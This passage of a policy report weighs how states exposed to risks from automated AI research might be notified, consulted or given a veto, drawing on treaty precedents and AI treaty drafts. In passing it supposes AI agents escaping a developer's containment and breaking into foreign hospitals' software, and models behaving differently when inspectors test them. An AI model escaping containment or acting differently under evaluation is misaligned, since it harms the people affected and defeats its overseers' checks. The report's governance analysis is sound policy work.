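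Generous outsiders can also misjudge what people need. Fung and Gray recount that the Gates Foundation gave about $100 million for AIDS treatment in Botswana. AIDS deaths fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics think the better-paid AIDS work drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. The people affected had had little chance to influence the plan. If an American company offered Kenya free medical AI in return for accepting a risk, it could easily make a similar mistake, and the Kenyan government would be better placed than the company to notice.

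### The cost of waiting

Too much caution can also harm people abroad. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose faster AI research would lead to medicines that prevented 5% of those deaths. The International Law Commission would give exposed states up to six months to reply to a notice, and if the medicines arrived six months later, about 1.5 million more people would die. About 95% of those deaths would be outside the United States, so a US government that ignored foreigners would also overlook most of the harm from delay.

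Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the project. If it cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would save 4.1 million expected lives, well over twice the 1.5 million lost by waiting. Lives saved and lost would be equal at a cut of about 0.2 percentage points. But if the risk were only 0.1% to begin with, even a wait that eliminated it would save 0.82 million expected lives, fewer than the 1.5 million lost. People who put the risk that low can therefore oppose delay without being callous.

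The 5% is a guess, and waiting would probably do less harm than that at first. Developers could keep using existing models for medical research while they held back from automating the design of new ones. New drugs also need trials, factories and clinics, and a faster AI laboratory in California does little to speed those up in rural Nigeria. Failing to bring someone a benefit is also morally different from putting that person in danger, though a parent whose child dies of malaria in the meantime won't find that persuasive.

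None of this justifies keeping exposed states out of the discussion. Nigerians would bear much of the risk and much of the harm from delay, so they have a better claim than most to say how the two compare. Their government has already said it prefers speed.

### Can governments speak for their people?

It is impossible to consult 8.2 billion people one by one, so governments are the obvious choice to speak for them. Governments run the cybersecurity agencies and many of the hospitals, and other states already know how to reach them. But some governments represent their people badly or not at all.

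Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that a government that systematically violates its own people's rights isn't legitimate, so its consent can't make anything else legitimate. They object that requiring every state's consent, which some defend as protection for weak countries, would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They add that weak states usually have less to fear from powerful ones inside an international institution than outside it.

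How much it matters whether a government represents its people depends on the kind of say it is given. A dictator who is warned about an escaped AI agent can have the hospitals' software patched, so there is a good case for notifying every government, however it came to power. In a consultation, an autocrat's objections may contain useful facts, and the state of origin can judge them on their merits. But consent is supposed to change what the state of origin may do to millions of people, and a ruler who never asked those people can't consent on their behalf.

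A democracy can also consent because it has little choice. Buchanan and Keohane point out that staying out of the World Trade Organization would hurt weak states so much that their agreement to its rules is barely voluntary. A country whose businesses depended on American AI might similarly accept any risk that came with it.

Elected governments also overlook minorities. Consulting only governments would have missed both the Saami objections to Harvard's balloon flight and the Marshall Islanders' petition against nuclear tests. Letting the foreign public comment directly, as the Espoo Convention does, partly remedies this.

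Future people have no spokesman. At the present rate, about as many people will be born in the next sixty years as are alive today, and a permanent loss of control over AI would harm them as much as anyone. Their interests can conflict with those of people alive now. An elderly patient gains from taking a risk to get a cure this decade, while someone born in 2060 would have had the cure anyway. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them. An international body could appoint someone similar for AI, though nobody could check whether the appointee's views matched what future people would want.

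A government may also welcome a risk that its people reject. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports surveys from 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. So worry doesn't simply rise with distance from the developers, and many Americans might be glad if foreign governments raised objections that their own government dismisses.

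Pew also asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 37% the United States and 27% China. These results modestly support letting national governments speak for their people, and are a clear sign that many people abroad don't want to leave the matter to the two main states of origin. But the questions were about AI in general, and someone who dislikes chatbots in schools may have no view on automated AI research, so governments can't treat the results as a mandate for or against such research. For better evidence, a government could ask its people about the risk directly, for instance whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death in return for faster medical progress.

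### What would make an international body legitimate?

Buchanan and Keohane look for "the ongoing consent of democratic states" that respect rights, though not necessarily of every such state, and then judge an institution mainly by how it behaves. They don't make legitimacy depend on consent alone, because no set of governments represents everyone well. They don't ask for a global democracy either, because the world has no shared public debate or political structure to support one. An institution shouldn't persist in violating basic human rights, should provide benefits that people couldn't get without it about as well as any feasible alternative would, and should follow its own rules. They criticise the International Monetary Fund on this last point because in the 1990s it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

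An AI body that passed on notices and held consultations could meet the second condition fairly easily, since without it most countries would have to rely on company announcements and whatever the US government chose to tell them. Following its own rules would be harder. If the body called a meeting when a Chinese developer crossed a capability threshold but not when an American one did, exposed states would be right to stop trusting it.

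Buchanan and Keohane put most weight on information, and say that outsiders, including campaigners and researchers as well as governments, must be able to find out how an institution works and challenge whom it answers to. If an institution persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, they should presume that it is illegitimate. Many AI companies and governments would fail a strict version of this test, sometimes because they have good reasons for secrecy, as with the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography. A body could keep such details secret and still publish who had seen them, why it had withheld them and what it had concluded about the risk. METR's report on Anthropic came close to this, but Anthropic itself chose what to redact.

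The standard also affects how much an American refusal should count. Buchanan and Keohane remark that an institution for restraining unjust wars would hardly lose legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war opposed it. By the same reasoning, American opposition wouldn't by itself discredit a body that other democracies had set up to limit the dangers of American AI, though it would leave that body without most of the information it needed.

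## Would a veto for exposed states be unworkable?

Someone who believes that Kenyans deserve a say in American AI research may still doubt that Kenya should have a veto. If every exposed state had one, any of almost two hundred governments could stop a project, and critics expect that at least one always would.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a project may go ahead only if all 193 members of the United Nations agree, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all 193 agree is 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14%. If each state has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance of approval drops to about 2%. For an even chance of approval, each state would have to refuse fewer than four projects in a thousand.

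Even a 2% refusal rate is probably too low. Nine states voted against the popular call to end destructive satellite tests. If each state refused an AI project 5% of the time, the chance that every state would approve it would be about 1 in 20,000.

The calculation exaggerates the problem, though, because governments don't decide independently. Many follow an ally or a regional group. If the 193 states formed ten blocs, and each bloc had a 1% chance of refusing, the chance of approval would be about 90%. Governments also negotiate. A developer that expected Kenya to refuse could offer better safeguards first, which is the kind of influence a veto is meant to give Kenya.

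The World Trade Organization makes its rules by consensus among more than 160 members, and it occasionally reaches an agreement. In 2022, after about two decades of talks, it agreed to limit fishing subsidies. Consensus is easier to reach because the WTO treats a decision as agreed if no member at the meeting objects, so a government that stays away can't block it. Even so, AI developers couldn't work with a process nearly that slow.

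### Holdouts and the price of consent

The economists James Buchanan (not the Allen Buchanan who wrote with Keohane) and Gordon Tullock studied the cost of getting people to agree in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask how many members of a group a sensible person would want to have to agree before the group acts. She has to weigh two costs:

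- External costs are the harm she suffers from decisions she opposes. They are highest if any one member can act for the whole group. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her.
- Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more members have to agree, and very steeply near unanimity.

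She should choose the rule with the lowest total, which for most decisions requires less than everyone's agreement.

Decision costs rise so steeply because of holdouts. If a project needs only a majority, its supporters can respond to an outrageous demand by seeking another member's vote instead. Under unanimity they need every member's consent, so each member can try to get the entire gain in exchange for its own. If each of the 192 states other than the state of origin asked for just 1% of the gain from an AI project, together they would be asking for nearly twice the total gain.

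When Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, every existing member had to agree, and Turkey held out. Its complaint that Sweden sheltered Kurdish militants at least concerned security, but Erdoğan also linked Turkey's approval to American F-16 fighter jets and an end to Canada's arms embargo on Turkey (AP, 2023). He approved Sweden's membership in January 2024, about 20 months after it applied. By then, Turkey expected the American government to ask Congress to approve a $20 billion sale of the jets, according to JURIST's *Türkiye formally endorses Sweden NATO membership after Erdogan approves parliamentary ratification* (2024).

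Sweden did join NATO, so requiring unanimity needn't cause paralysis. But if an exposed state sold its consent to an AI project for fighter jets, its people would face the same risk as before. If Kenya instead consented in return for money to secure its hospitals, it would be getting something close to fair compensation for the danger. A treaty could require that any conditions relate to the risk, though a government that wanted jets could still cite safety in public while negotiating for the jets in private.

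Buchanan and Tullock also give a good argument for a veto. When a decision could harm someone very severely, the harm she can expect stays high until almost everyone has to agree, so she may reasonably accept a great deal of bargaining to be safe. Their example is a zoning board that wants to allow a new use for a piece of land and may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbours. Losing control of AI would do far more harm than an unwelcome use of neighbouring land.

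But people can protect themselves against severe damage without each having a veto. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where 20% of the nearby owners must object to block such a change. An owner who holds out for too much can't be sure that enough neighbours will join her, so she has good reason to accept a reasonable offer. Among 193 states, a 20% rule would require 39 objectors. Even if it took only five refusals to block a project, and each state refused with a probability of 1%, the chance of approval would be 95%, compared with 14% with individual vetoes.

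In the same chapter, Buchanan and Tullock argue that groups whose members have little in common have the most need for near-unanimity, because the members fear each other's decisions. But these groups also find it hardest to agree, so Buchanan and Tullock conclude that they should decide fewer things collectively. For AI, that would mean leaving the decision to developers and their home governments, but other states want to be involved because of the risk those developers and governments impose on them.

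### Five honest judges

A veto could go wrong even if every government wanted what was best for the world. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The most optimistic country has then decided for all twenty, and it is also the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles a problem with auctions, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overrated what was for sale.

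The curse can be strong even in a small group. Suppose an AI project has a true value of −1, where anything below zero does more harm than good. Five judges each estimate the value, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A judge mistakes the project for a good one if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time.

If any one judge may start the project, it stays on hold only if all five see that it is harmful. The probability of this is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the project goes ahead 58% of the time. Under majority rule, it goes ahead only if at least three judges make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time.

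Now suppose that the true value is +1 and that any judge may block the project. Each judge has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and the project goes ahead only if none of them does, which happens 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases formally equivalent to the original curse, "with merely the sign reversed".

| Rule | A harmful project (−1) goes ahead | A good project (+1) goes ahead |
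|---|---|---|
| Any one judge may start it | 58% | 99.99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Any one judge may block it | 0.01% | 42% |

The objection that one party shouldn't decide for everyone applies equally to a veto and to acting alone. A veto would let one pessimistic government decide for everyone (bottom row), but at present one optimistic company can do so (top row). An American developer that raised this objection to a veto would have to explain why it doesn't also rule out acting alone.

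With 193 judges instead of five, a veto would block a project worth +1 almost every time. A project would need to be worth about +2.7 to have an even chance of going ahead. Under majority rule, extra judges improve the decision because their independent errors tend to cancel out.

Someone might still want a veto because, in the table, it lets through only one harmful project in 10,000. If good and harmful projects are equally common, then with five judges a veto does better than majority rule when a harmful project does more than about 18 times as much damage as a good one does good. People who fear that self-improvement could end in permanent loss of control would put the ratio far higher.

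But majority rule can be just as cautious. If the five judges approved only projects they rated at least slightly above +1, a majority would also let through just one harmful project in 10,000, and it would approve 49% of the good ones, compared with 42% under a veto. With more judges, majority rule's advantage would be much larger. So a high risk is a reason to demand strong evidence of safety, but not much of a reason to let each government decide alone what counts as strong enough.

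The model assumes that judges make independent errors, but real governments might all rely on the same company's risk report. If the report were wrong, most of them would be wrong together, and a majority vote would offer little protection. A state with its own experts might then be the only one to notice the error. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an American drug reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide while other countries were selling it, and saved many American children from the birth defects it caused. But her refusal applied only to the American market, whereas a veto would let Kenya block AI research in the United States.

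People who know about the curse can also correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone considering acting alone should ask how good the idea is likely to be, given that everybody else has decided against it. Under their cautious rule for a case in which most ideas have little value either way, someone in a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and someone in a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. By the same logic, a government with a veto should use it only if the project looks very bad. This is sound advice, but it only works if governments are willing to follow it.

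Bostrom and his colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored the majority, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone did some good. AI companies do not seem to defer too much. A maverick's mistake is also easier to forgive when other people can undo it.

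If majority rule is better than either extreme, someone must still decide which states vote. Bostrom and colleagues argue that including only the states able to carry out the project would tilt the vote towards optimists, since other states may lack the ability because they thought the project a bad idea and never developed it. On AI, such a vote would include the United States and China but exclude nearly every exposed state. The paper also gives a reason to exclude a state that intends to go ahead whatever the result, because it would influence what others may do without accepting any limit on itself. The paper doesn't settle who should vote, but its argument supports giving exposed states a say more strongly than it supports giving them a veto.

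### Rivals and working vetoes

Governments often care more about beating each other than about finding the right answer. China could veto every American project to catch up, and the United States could do the same to China. Either could hide its motive by citing safety, because a loss of control in one country really would endanger the other.

If the two governments kept vetoing each other's projects, AI self-improvement would largely stop, which would relieve anyone who considers it too dangerous to attempt. But a halt based on hostile vetoes would last only until one side ignored the other, and it would lack the terms an openly negotiated ban could set: what it covers, how to check compliance and when to lift it.

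A treaty could make a veto less useful for hindering rivals by letting a state block only what it forbids its own developers to do. China, for example, would have to halt its own research to halt America's. The rule would require inspections in both countries, and either could still ask an ally with no AI industry to refuse on its behalf. If states had only a right to consultation, a hostile objection would delay the developer but couldn't stop the project.

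Rivals have sometimes made unanimity work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for exporting nuclear equipment and materials, decides by consensus. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in 1975 after India tested a nuclear device. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) reports that the two superpowers cooperated in it throughout the Cold War and agreed to keep their wider politics out. The members drafted their first guidelines in a few weeks because there were few of them and both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

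The group now has 48 members, and their interests have diverged:

- In 2008 the United States wanted to sell reactors to India, which didn't allow inspections of all its nuclear activities as the rules required. The NSG made an exception for India, but only after American pressure on reluctant members.
- By 2015 China was refusing to support India's entry into the group as long as the United States kept China out of a similar group for missile technology.
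- India and Pakistan applied to join in 2016, and members couldn't agree on either. Rafael Grossi, a former chairman, had got India to promise in principle that it wouldn't use its future veto against Pakistan. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, notes that the group has made no decision on new members since 2018.

Even so, the NSG governs trade worth about $15 billion a year. It can function despite these quarrels because its members need consensus only to change the rules or admit a new member. Each government licenses its own exports, which is how Russia supplied India and China supplied Pakistan over the objections of many other members. The NSG is therefore a reasonable precedent for a few dozen states agreeing on common rules for AI, but it provides little evidence about whether 193 states could approve individual projects.

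The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when members can't agree. Russia recently blocked several additions to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and technology with military uses. A growing number of states and the European Union adopted those controls on their own, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Here, as in the chrysotile deadlock, the veto protected exporters from new restrictions. A veto would protect exposed states only if a treaty banned research until they agreed, and a state of origin has little reason to join such a treaty.

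Many international bodies require unanimity despite these problems. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) argue that unanimity is often the best rule when nobody can force a sovereign state to obey. In their model, a government that loses a vote complies only if it values future cooperation more than what it would gain by defecting now. If it doesn't, the members should act only when all of them agree. Unanimity is most likely to be the best rule on high-stakes issues, so the model might seem to favour a veto over AI.

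However, the model is about joint action that works only if everybody takes part, such as a common tariff. An American and Chinese pause in AI research would fit it well, since each country would want the other's agreement before stopping. Permission for an American project doesn't fit, because Barbados would only say yes or no, and the United States would have to obey. The United States would be most tempted to ignore Barbados when a project seemed likely to give it a decisive lead over China, which might also be when the project was most dangerous.

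Giving up unanimity doesn't solve every problem. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes find that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design one that allows efficient decisions and still protects each member's legitimate interests.

### Objections to any outside say

Holdouts and lone pessimists are a problem only if one state can stop a project. Critics also raise practical objections that could apply even if other states didn't have that power. These objections deserve more attention because they could rule out consultation too.

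**Secrecy.** To judge a project, other governments need information about it, and some of them would leak it or pass it to their own developers. As with refusals, a small chance for each government becomes a large one across all of them. If each of 193 governments had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of it staying secret would be only 14%. Some secrets, such as a method for breaking widely used encryption, are dangerous in themselves.

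Secrecy is a strong objection to a veto, a moderate one to consultation and a weak one to a basic warning, because each requires more information than the next. For a warning to help Kenya prepare its hospitals, it needs to cover only roughly when the work will start, what could go wrong and whom to call. If Kenya is consulted on how to improve the safeguards, it also needs test results. If it has a veto, it would want proof that the safeguards work before giving informed consent, which could mean access to the model itself. Without that proof, a cautious minister would probably refuse, since voters would blame her for a disaster she had approved but not for the loss of a medicine the work might have produced.

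Under a veto, a decision has to wait for the slowest government. If each state independently had a 99% chance of answering on time, all 193 would do so only 14% of the time. Real governments are much less reliable, as the questions they have left unanswered under the Rotterdam Convention show. Counting silence as consent would end the wait, but it would disadvantage countries with too few officials to answer in time.

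Consultation can have a deadline without this drawback, because a state that replies late loses only its chance to comment on that project. Consultation would still cause some delay, but developers partly choose how fast they work. If research moves too fast for any outsider to examine, the company's own reviewers are probably struggling to keep up too.

AI companies hand research over to their models gradually, so there is no clear moment for other states to approve. A veto would need a set trigger, such as a capability threshold, and a developer could stop just short of it or dispute whether it had crossed it.

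Regular renewals would solve part of the problem but give every state repeated chances to refuse. Even if each state refused only one request in a thousand, a single request would have an 82% chance of approval, and the chance of four in a row being approved would be 46%. A company could hardly build a laboratory that any government might close at the next renewal. Sharing information and consulting other states would work much better when change is gradual. A developer could report every three months on how much research its models were doing, and nobody would have to agree on the exact day when that research became dangerous.

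Strict rules in one country may drive research to another. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national laws doesn't solve the unilateralist's curse when a project affects the whole world, because the country most optimistic about the project is the most likely to allow it. If twenty states gave each other a veto, a developer could look for a state outside the agreement. Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States did not join even the much weaker Finnish and Norwegian appeal, so a developer there might not have to move.

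Moving abroad is hard for an AI developer. It needs huge numbers of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and specialists willing to relocate, and few countries can offer all three. Its home government can also regulate what it does abroad. The objection is therefore stronger the more a company would gain by leaving. Few companies would rebuild a data centre overseas to avoid notifying other governments, but one facing an almost certain veto would have little to lose by trying.

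## What kind of say could exposed states have without a veto?

States have tried many arrangements that give other states a say but no veto, mostly for missiles, rivers and chemicals. These arrangements differ in how long they delay the state of origin and in who makes the final decision.

### Notice, reasons and inquiries

Early notice would burden the state of origin least. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia promised to keep sending these notices even when it suspended its main nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023. A notice doesn't reveal how the missile works, and it makes a test less likely to be mistaken for an attack. A notice about AI could be almost as short. But the state of origin would be free to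 ignore any reply, and a government without experts may not know how to write one.

Consultation is stronger if both sides must give reasons. The *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), a treaty on shared rivers, requires a state that plans potentially harmful works to send its technical data to the other states on the river. If one of those states thinks the works would break the treaty's rules, it must attach a "documented explanation" to its reply. Having to explain an objection discourages governments from objecting just to gain leverage.

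Four countries on the lower Mekong have a similar procedure. In September 2010 Laos told Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam that it planned a dam across the main river at Xayaburi. Cambodia and Vietnam wanted more time and more studies. Laos began building anyway in 2012, but the developer spent roughly $400 million extra to let fish and sediment pass the dam. Exposed states can get a safer project through consultation, but the state of origin still decides for itself whether the project is acceptable.

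An expert inquiry takes away some of that judgement. Under the Espoo Convention, an exposed state can get one even if the other government won't cooperate. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. No member has used this right, probably because the demand amounts to a public accusation. An AI treaty could make inquiries more routine, for example by letting any ten exposed states request one when they receive a notice. The inspectors would still have to judge a model that may behave differently when they test it.

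### Delay and conditions

A suspensive delay stops the work for a fixed time while talks continue. Under the watercourses convention, a notified state has six months to reply, and six more if it finds the plan especially difficult to evaluate. During that time the planning state may not proceed without the notified state's consent, so the notified state has a temporary veto. If the notified state objects with reasons, it can ask for another six-month halt during the negotiations. The longest wait is about 18 months. At METR's estimated pace, AI would progress as much in that time as it would have in three years at the old rate.

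Under Article 18 of the UN Watercourses Convention, a state that received no notice can also demand talks and a six-month halt. If a state ignores a notice, the project can proceed. If that state later claims compensation, the planning state may deduct costs it would have avoided if that state had objected in time. This gives governments a good reason to answer, which many lack under the Rotterdam Convention.

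China voted against the watercourses convention in 1997, and the United States voted for it but never joined. The European Union has a quicker notice-and-wait procedure that works well. A member government that drafts a new technical rule for products must notify the others and wait three months, or six if one of them objects in detail. If it skips the notice, national courts won't enforce the rule against companies. Exposed states have no court that could impose a similar consequence on an American developer that gave no notice, and a company that waits may fall behind competitors that don't.

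Under conditional approval, the work may go ahead only on terms set by an international body. For example, companies that want to explore for minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, need a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Once the Authority's experts recommend a plan, its council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities in each of several interest groups, so a lone objector can't block it. The Authority has approved about thirty exploration contracts.

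The International Seabed Authority's main weakness is that non-members can ignore it. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. Conditional approval would be even harder to establish for AI, because a laboratory in California is on American territory, whereas the deep seabed belongs to no state.

### The ozone treaty's majority rule

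The best precedent for binding a minority is the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list without waiting for each parliament to ratify the change:

- The secretariat sends a proposal to every member at least six months before the meeting.
- The members try to reach consensus.
- If they can't, a two-thirds majority decides. It must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
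- The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

The first version of the rule favoured rich countries. The two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest users could block a change together. In 1990 members agreed to replace this condition with the two separate majorities, in an amendment published by the UN Environment Programme. The AI equivalent of the old condition would be weighting votes by computing power, which would give the most influence to the states creating the risk.

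The procedure can be fast. In November 1992 members moved up the end of most CFC use in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. The new limits took effect the following September, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that they bound all members. Members have always reached consensus on such changes, so nobody knows how an outvoted state would behave. The possibility of a vote probably helps them agree, since a lone objector gains little by holding out.

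An AI treaty could use the same rule to lower a capability threshold or add a safety test. Kenya would then have a vote on the standards for every project, and no developer would need permission from 193 states for each new model. But the ozone rule covers only chemicals that members have already agreed to control. Adding another takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, whereas AI developers have no obvious substitute for faster research.

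### Whose votes should count?

Suppose nine states belong to an AI treaty. Three host frontier developers and have populations of 1.4 billion, 340 million and 60 million. The other six have populations of 1.4 billion, 240 million, 50 million, 6 million, 3 million and 1 million. Every decision needs two-thirds of the votes. Under the double-majority rule, a decision also needs support from more than half of the hosts and more than half of the other states.

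| Proposal and supporters | One state, one vote | Population weights | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban automated AI research (the smallest host and every non-host except the largest) | Passes, 6 of 9 | Fails, 10% | Fails, 1 of 3 hosts |
| Abolish inspections (the two larger hosts and the largest non-host) | Fails, 3 of 9 | Passes, 90% | Fails, 3 of 9 |
| Require an inspection before research is automated (the two larger hosts and every non-host except the largest) | Passes, 7 of 9 | Fails, 58% | Passes, 2 of 3 hosts and 5 of 6 others |

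In the example, equal votes let states with a tenth of the people impose a ban on the rest. Similarly, the smallest two-thirds of actual UN members have only about 8% of the world's population. The problem with weighting votes by population is that either of the two largest states in the example could block a decision alone. China and India, with about 35% of the world's people, could do so together.

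The double majority is the fairest of the three for AI because it passes only the proposal with wide support in both groups. But if the United States and China were the only hosts, a majority of hosts would require both, so each would have a veto. Drafters could avoid this by widening the host group to include, for example, states with very large data centres or essential chip factories.

### Paying for the damage

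A right to compensation lets exposed states claim payment after they are harmed, but it gives them no say beforehand. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981.

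A similar rule could make the state of origin pay whenever agents escaped from a developer and damaged a foreign hospital. Tran considers both this kind of strict liability and pooled funds. If AI developers paid into a fund in advance, the hospital could get its money before anyone had proved whose agents were responsible. The fund could also charge more to developers with poor containment, which would give them a reason to improve it.

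Private insurance works best when the victims and losses are easy to identify. Tran notes that insurers are already trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors. For nuclear accidents, governments often have to cover what insurers can't, and taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should do the same for AI companies. Compensation is useful for a hospital break-in, but no fund could pay for a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, so it can't replace a say in whether to take that risk.

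### What AI treaty proposals give exposed states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out its draft agreement, which would ban large training runs and restrict research that makes AI more capable. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. A member such as Kenya would have a few rights of its own:

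- It could raise a concern about another member, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
- It could request an inspection, but the whole council would have to agree.
- It could send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict.
- It could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

The council could also invite Kenya to a debate and show it sensitive information, but wouldn't have to.

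Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default by letting any single council member block an inspection, even at a site on its own territory.

They defend the small council by arguing that it reflects where power lies and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve each change. Because the agreement would ban the most dangerous work, exposed states would be much safer under it than they are now. They would need a voice mainly when the council considered loosening the ban, but the draft gives them none. The council could amend the agreement without asking other members, and a member that left in protest would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips.

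A related earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would give exposed states far more say. It comes from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Every member would have one vote in a general conference, which would elect ten of the fifteen council members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats, without a veto, and a simple majority could order an inspection. The United States and China would find this harder to accept, but Kenya would have a better reason to join.

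*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, argues that a "legitimate and globally representative process" should make every decision about risks to all humanity. Exposed states would want that principle. All members would meet in a conference, and a separate council would set the limits of acceptable risk. But the paper doesn't specify how the council would vote, and it would let a core group of states adopt the safety rules first. Those states could easily choose rules that suited themselves and leave latecomers to accept them.

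*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty that would give experts more of the power. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide which models need oversight. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure its development paused. A country with its own institute would have some influence, and regional institutes could serve countries without one. But an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so a regional institute serving Kenya might have to trust American test results. The treaty would need a rule for what happens when institutes disagree.

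The ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva puts more weight on what poorer countries would gain. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes binding rules only for extreme dangers, such as loss of control, and only for the most powerful systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI would regularly review the threshold for these rules. Countries that accept the rules would get help with computing power and open models, and money to send officials to the negotiations. Stauffacher notes that 118 countries belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. Paying for their delegates would be cheap, and a vote is of little use to a government that can't afford to attend. But better access to AI wouldn't give these countries any control over an American training run.

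### From a threshold to a decision

A workable procedure could borrow from several of these models. Suppose the United States belongs to a treaty with 193 members, and an American developer is close to automating most of its research. The treaty has a warning threshold, which a developer crosses when AI makes its models improve 1.5 times as fast as before. That is deliberately lower than the doubling in Anthropic's own policy, so that other states hear about the plan before the most dangerous stage. The calendar might look like this:

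| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer crosses the warning threshold and has three days to tell the American government. |
| 7 | The government notifies every member of the plan, its main dangers and a contact point. |
| 10 | Six inspectors begin work at the developer's offices. |
| 35 | Exposed states' time for questions and reasoned objections runs out. |
| 40 | The inspectors send every member a summary of their findings. |
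| 45–55 | The states that replied hold one joint consultation with the American government. |
| 60 | The American government publishes its decision and answers the main objections. |

In the meantime the developer could keep using its existing models, but couldn't hand over any more of its research. Kenya might ask whether escaped agents could break into its hospitals' software. Barbados could let a shared regional office of experts reply for it, so that it could still comment despite having a small civil service.

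The halt would last another 60 days if the inspectors couldn't confirm that containment worked, or if 39 members, a fifth of the total, objected and gave reasons. During that time a double majority could require safeguards from a fixed list in the treaty, such as fewer agents or human approval of each experiment. Without that list, a majority could set conditions that no developer could meet. If the members didn't agree on any safeguards, the American government would decide alone on day 120. Exposed states could therefore delay the project by four months at most, or about eight months of progress at the old rate.

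The six inspectors would come from a standing list of perhaps 60 experts. The American government could strike some names but not all, and other members would choose at least four of the six. The inspectors would work on the developer's own computers and take no files away. Their summary would cover whether the developer had measured its progress honestly, whether containment worked and what could happen if it failed. The details would stay in a confidential annex at the site. If each inspector had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, it would stay secret 94% of the time, compared with 14% if 193 governments each had the same chance of leaking it.

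METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment of Anthropic, so 30 days would be enough only for inspectors who already knew the company's systems. The inspectors, rather than the developer, should decide what the summary leaves out.

In an emergency, the treaty would need to let people stop work faster than its normal schedule allows. If agents escaped, the developer would have to halt the project at once, and its government would have to warn every member within 24 hours. Both MIRI drafts let the head of the technical staff tighten limits immediately for 30 days. After that, the newer draft would let the US or China alone end the change, while the older one would leave the decision to a council majority. The older rule is better for exposed states, because a state whose developer caused the emergency couldn't end the restrictions by itself.

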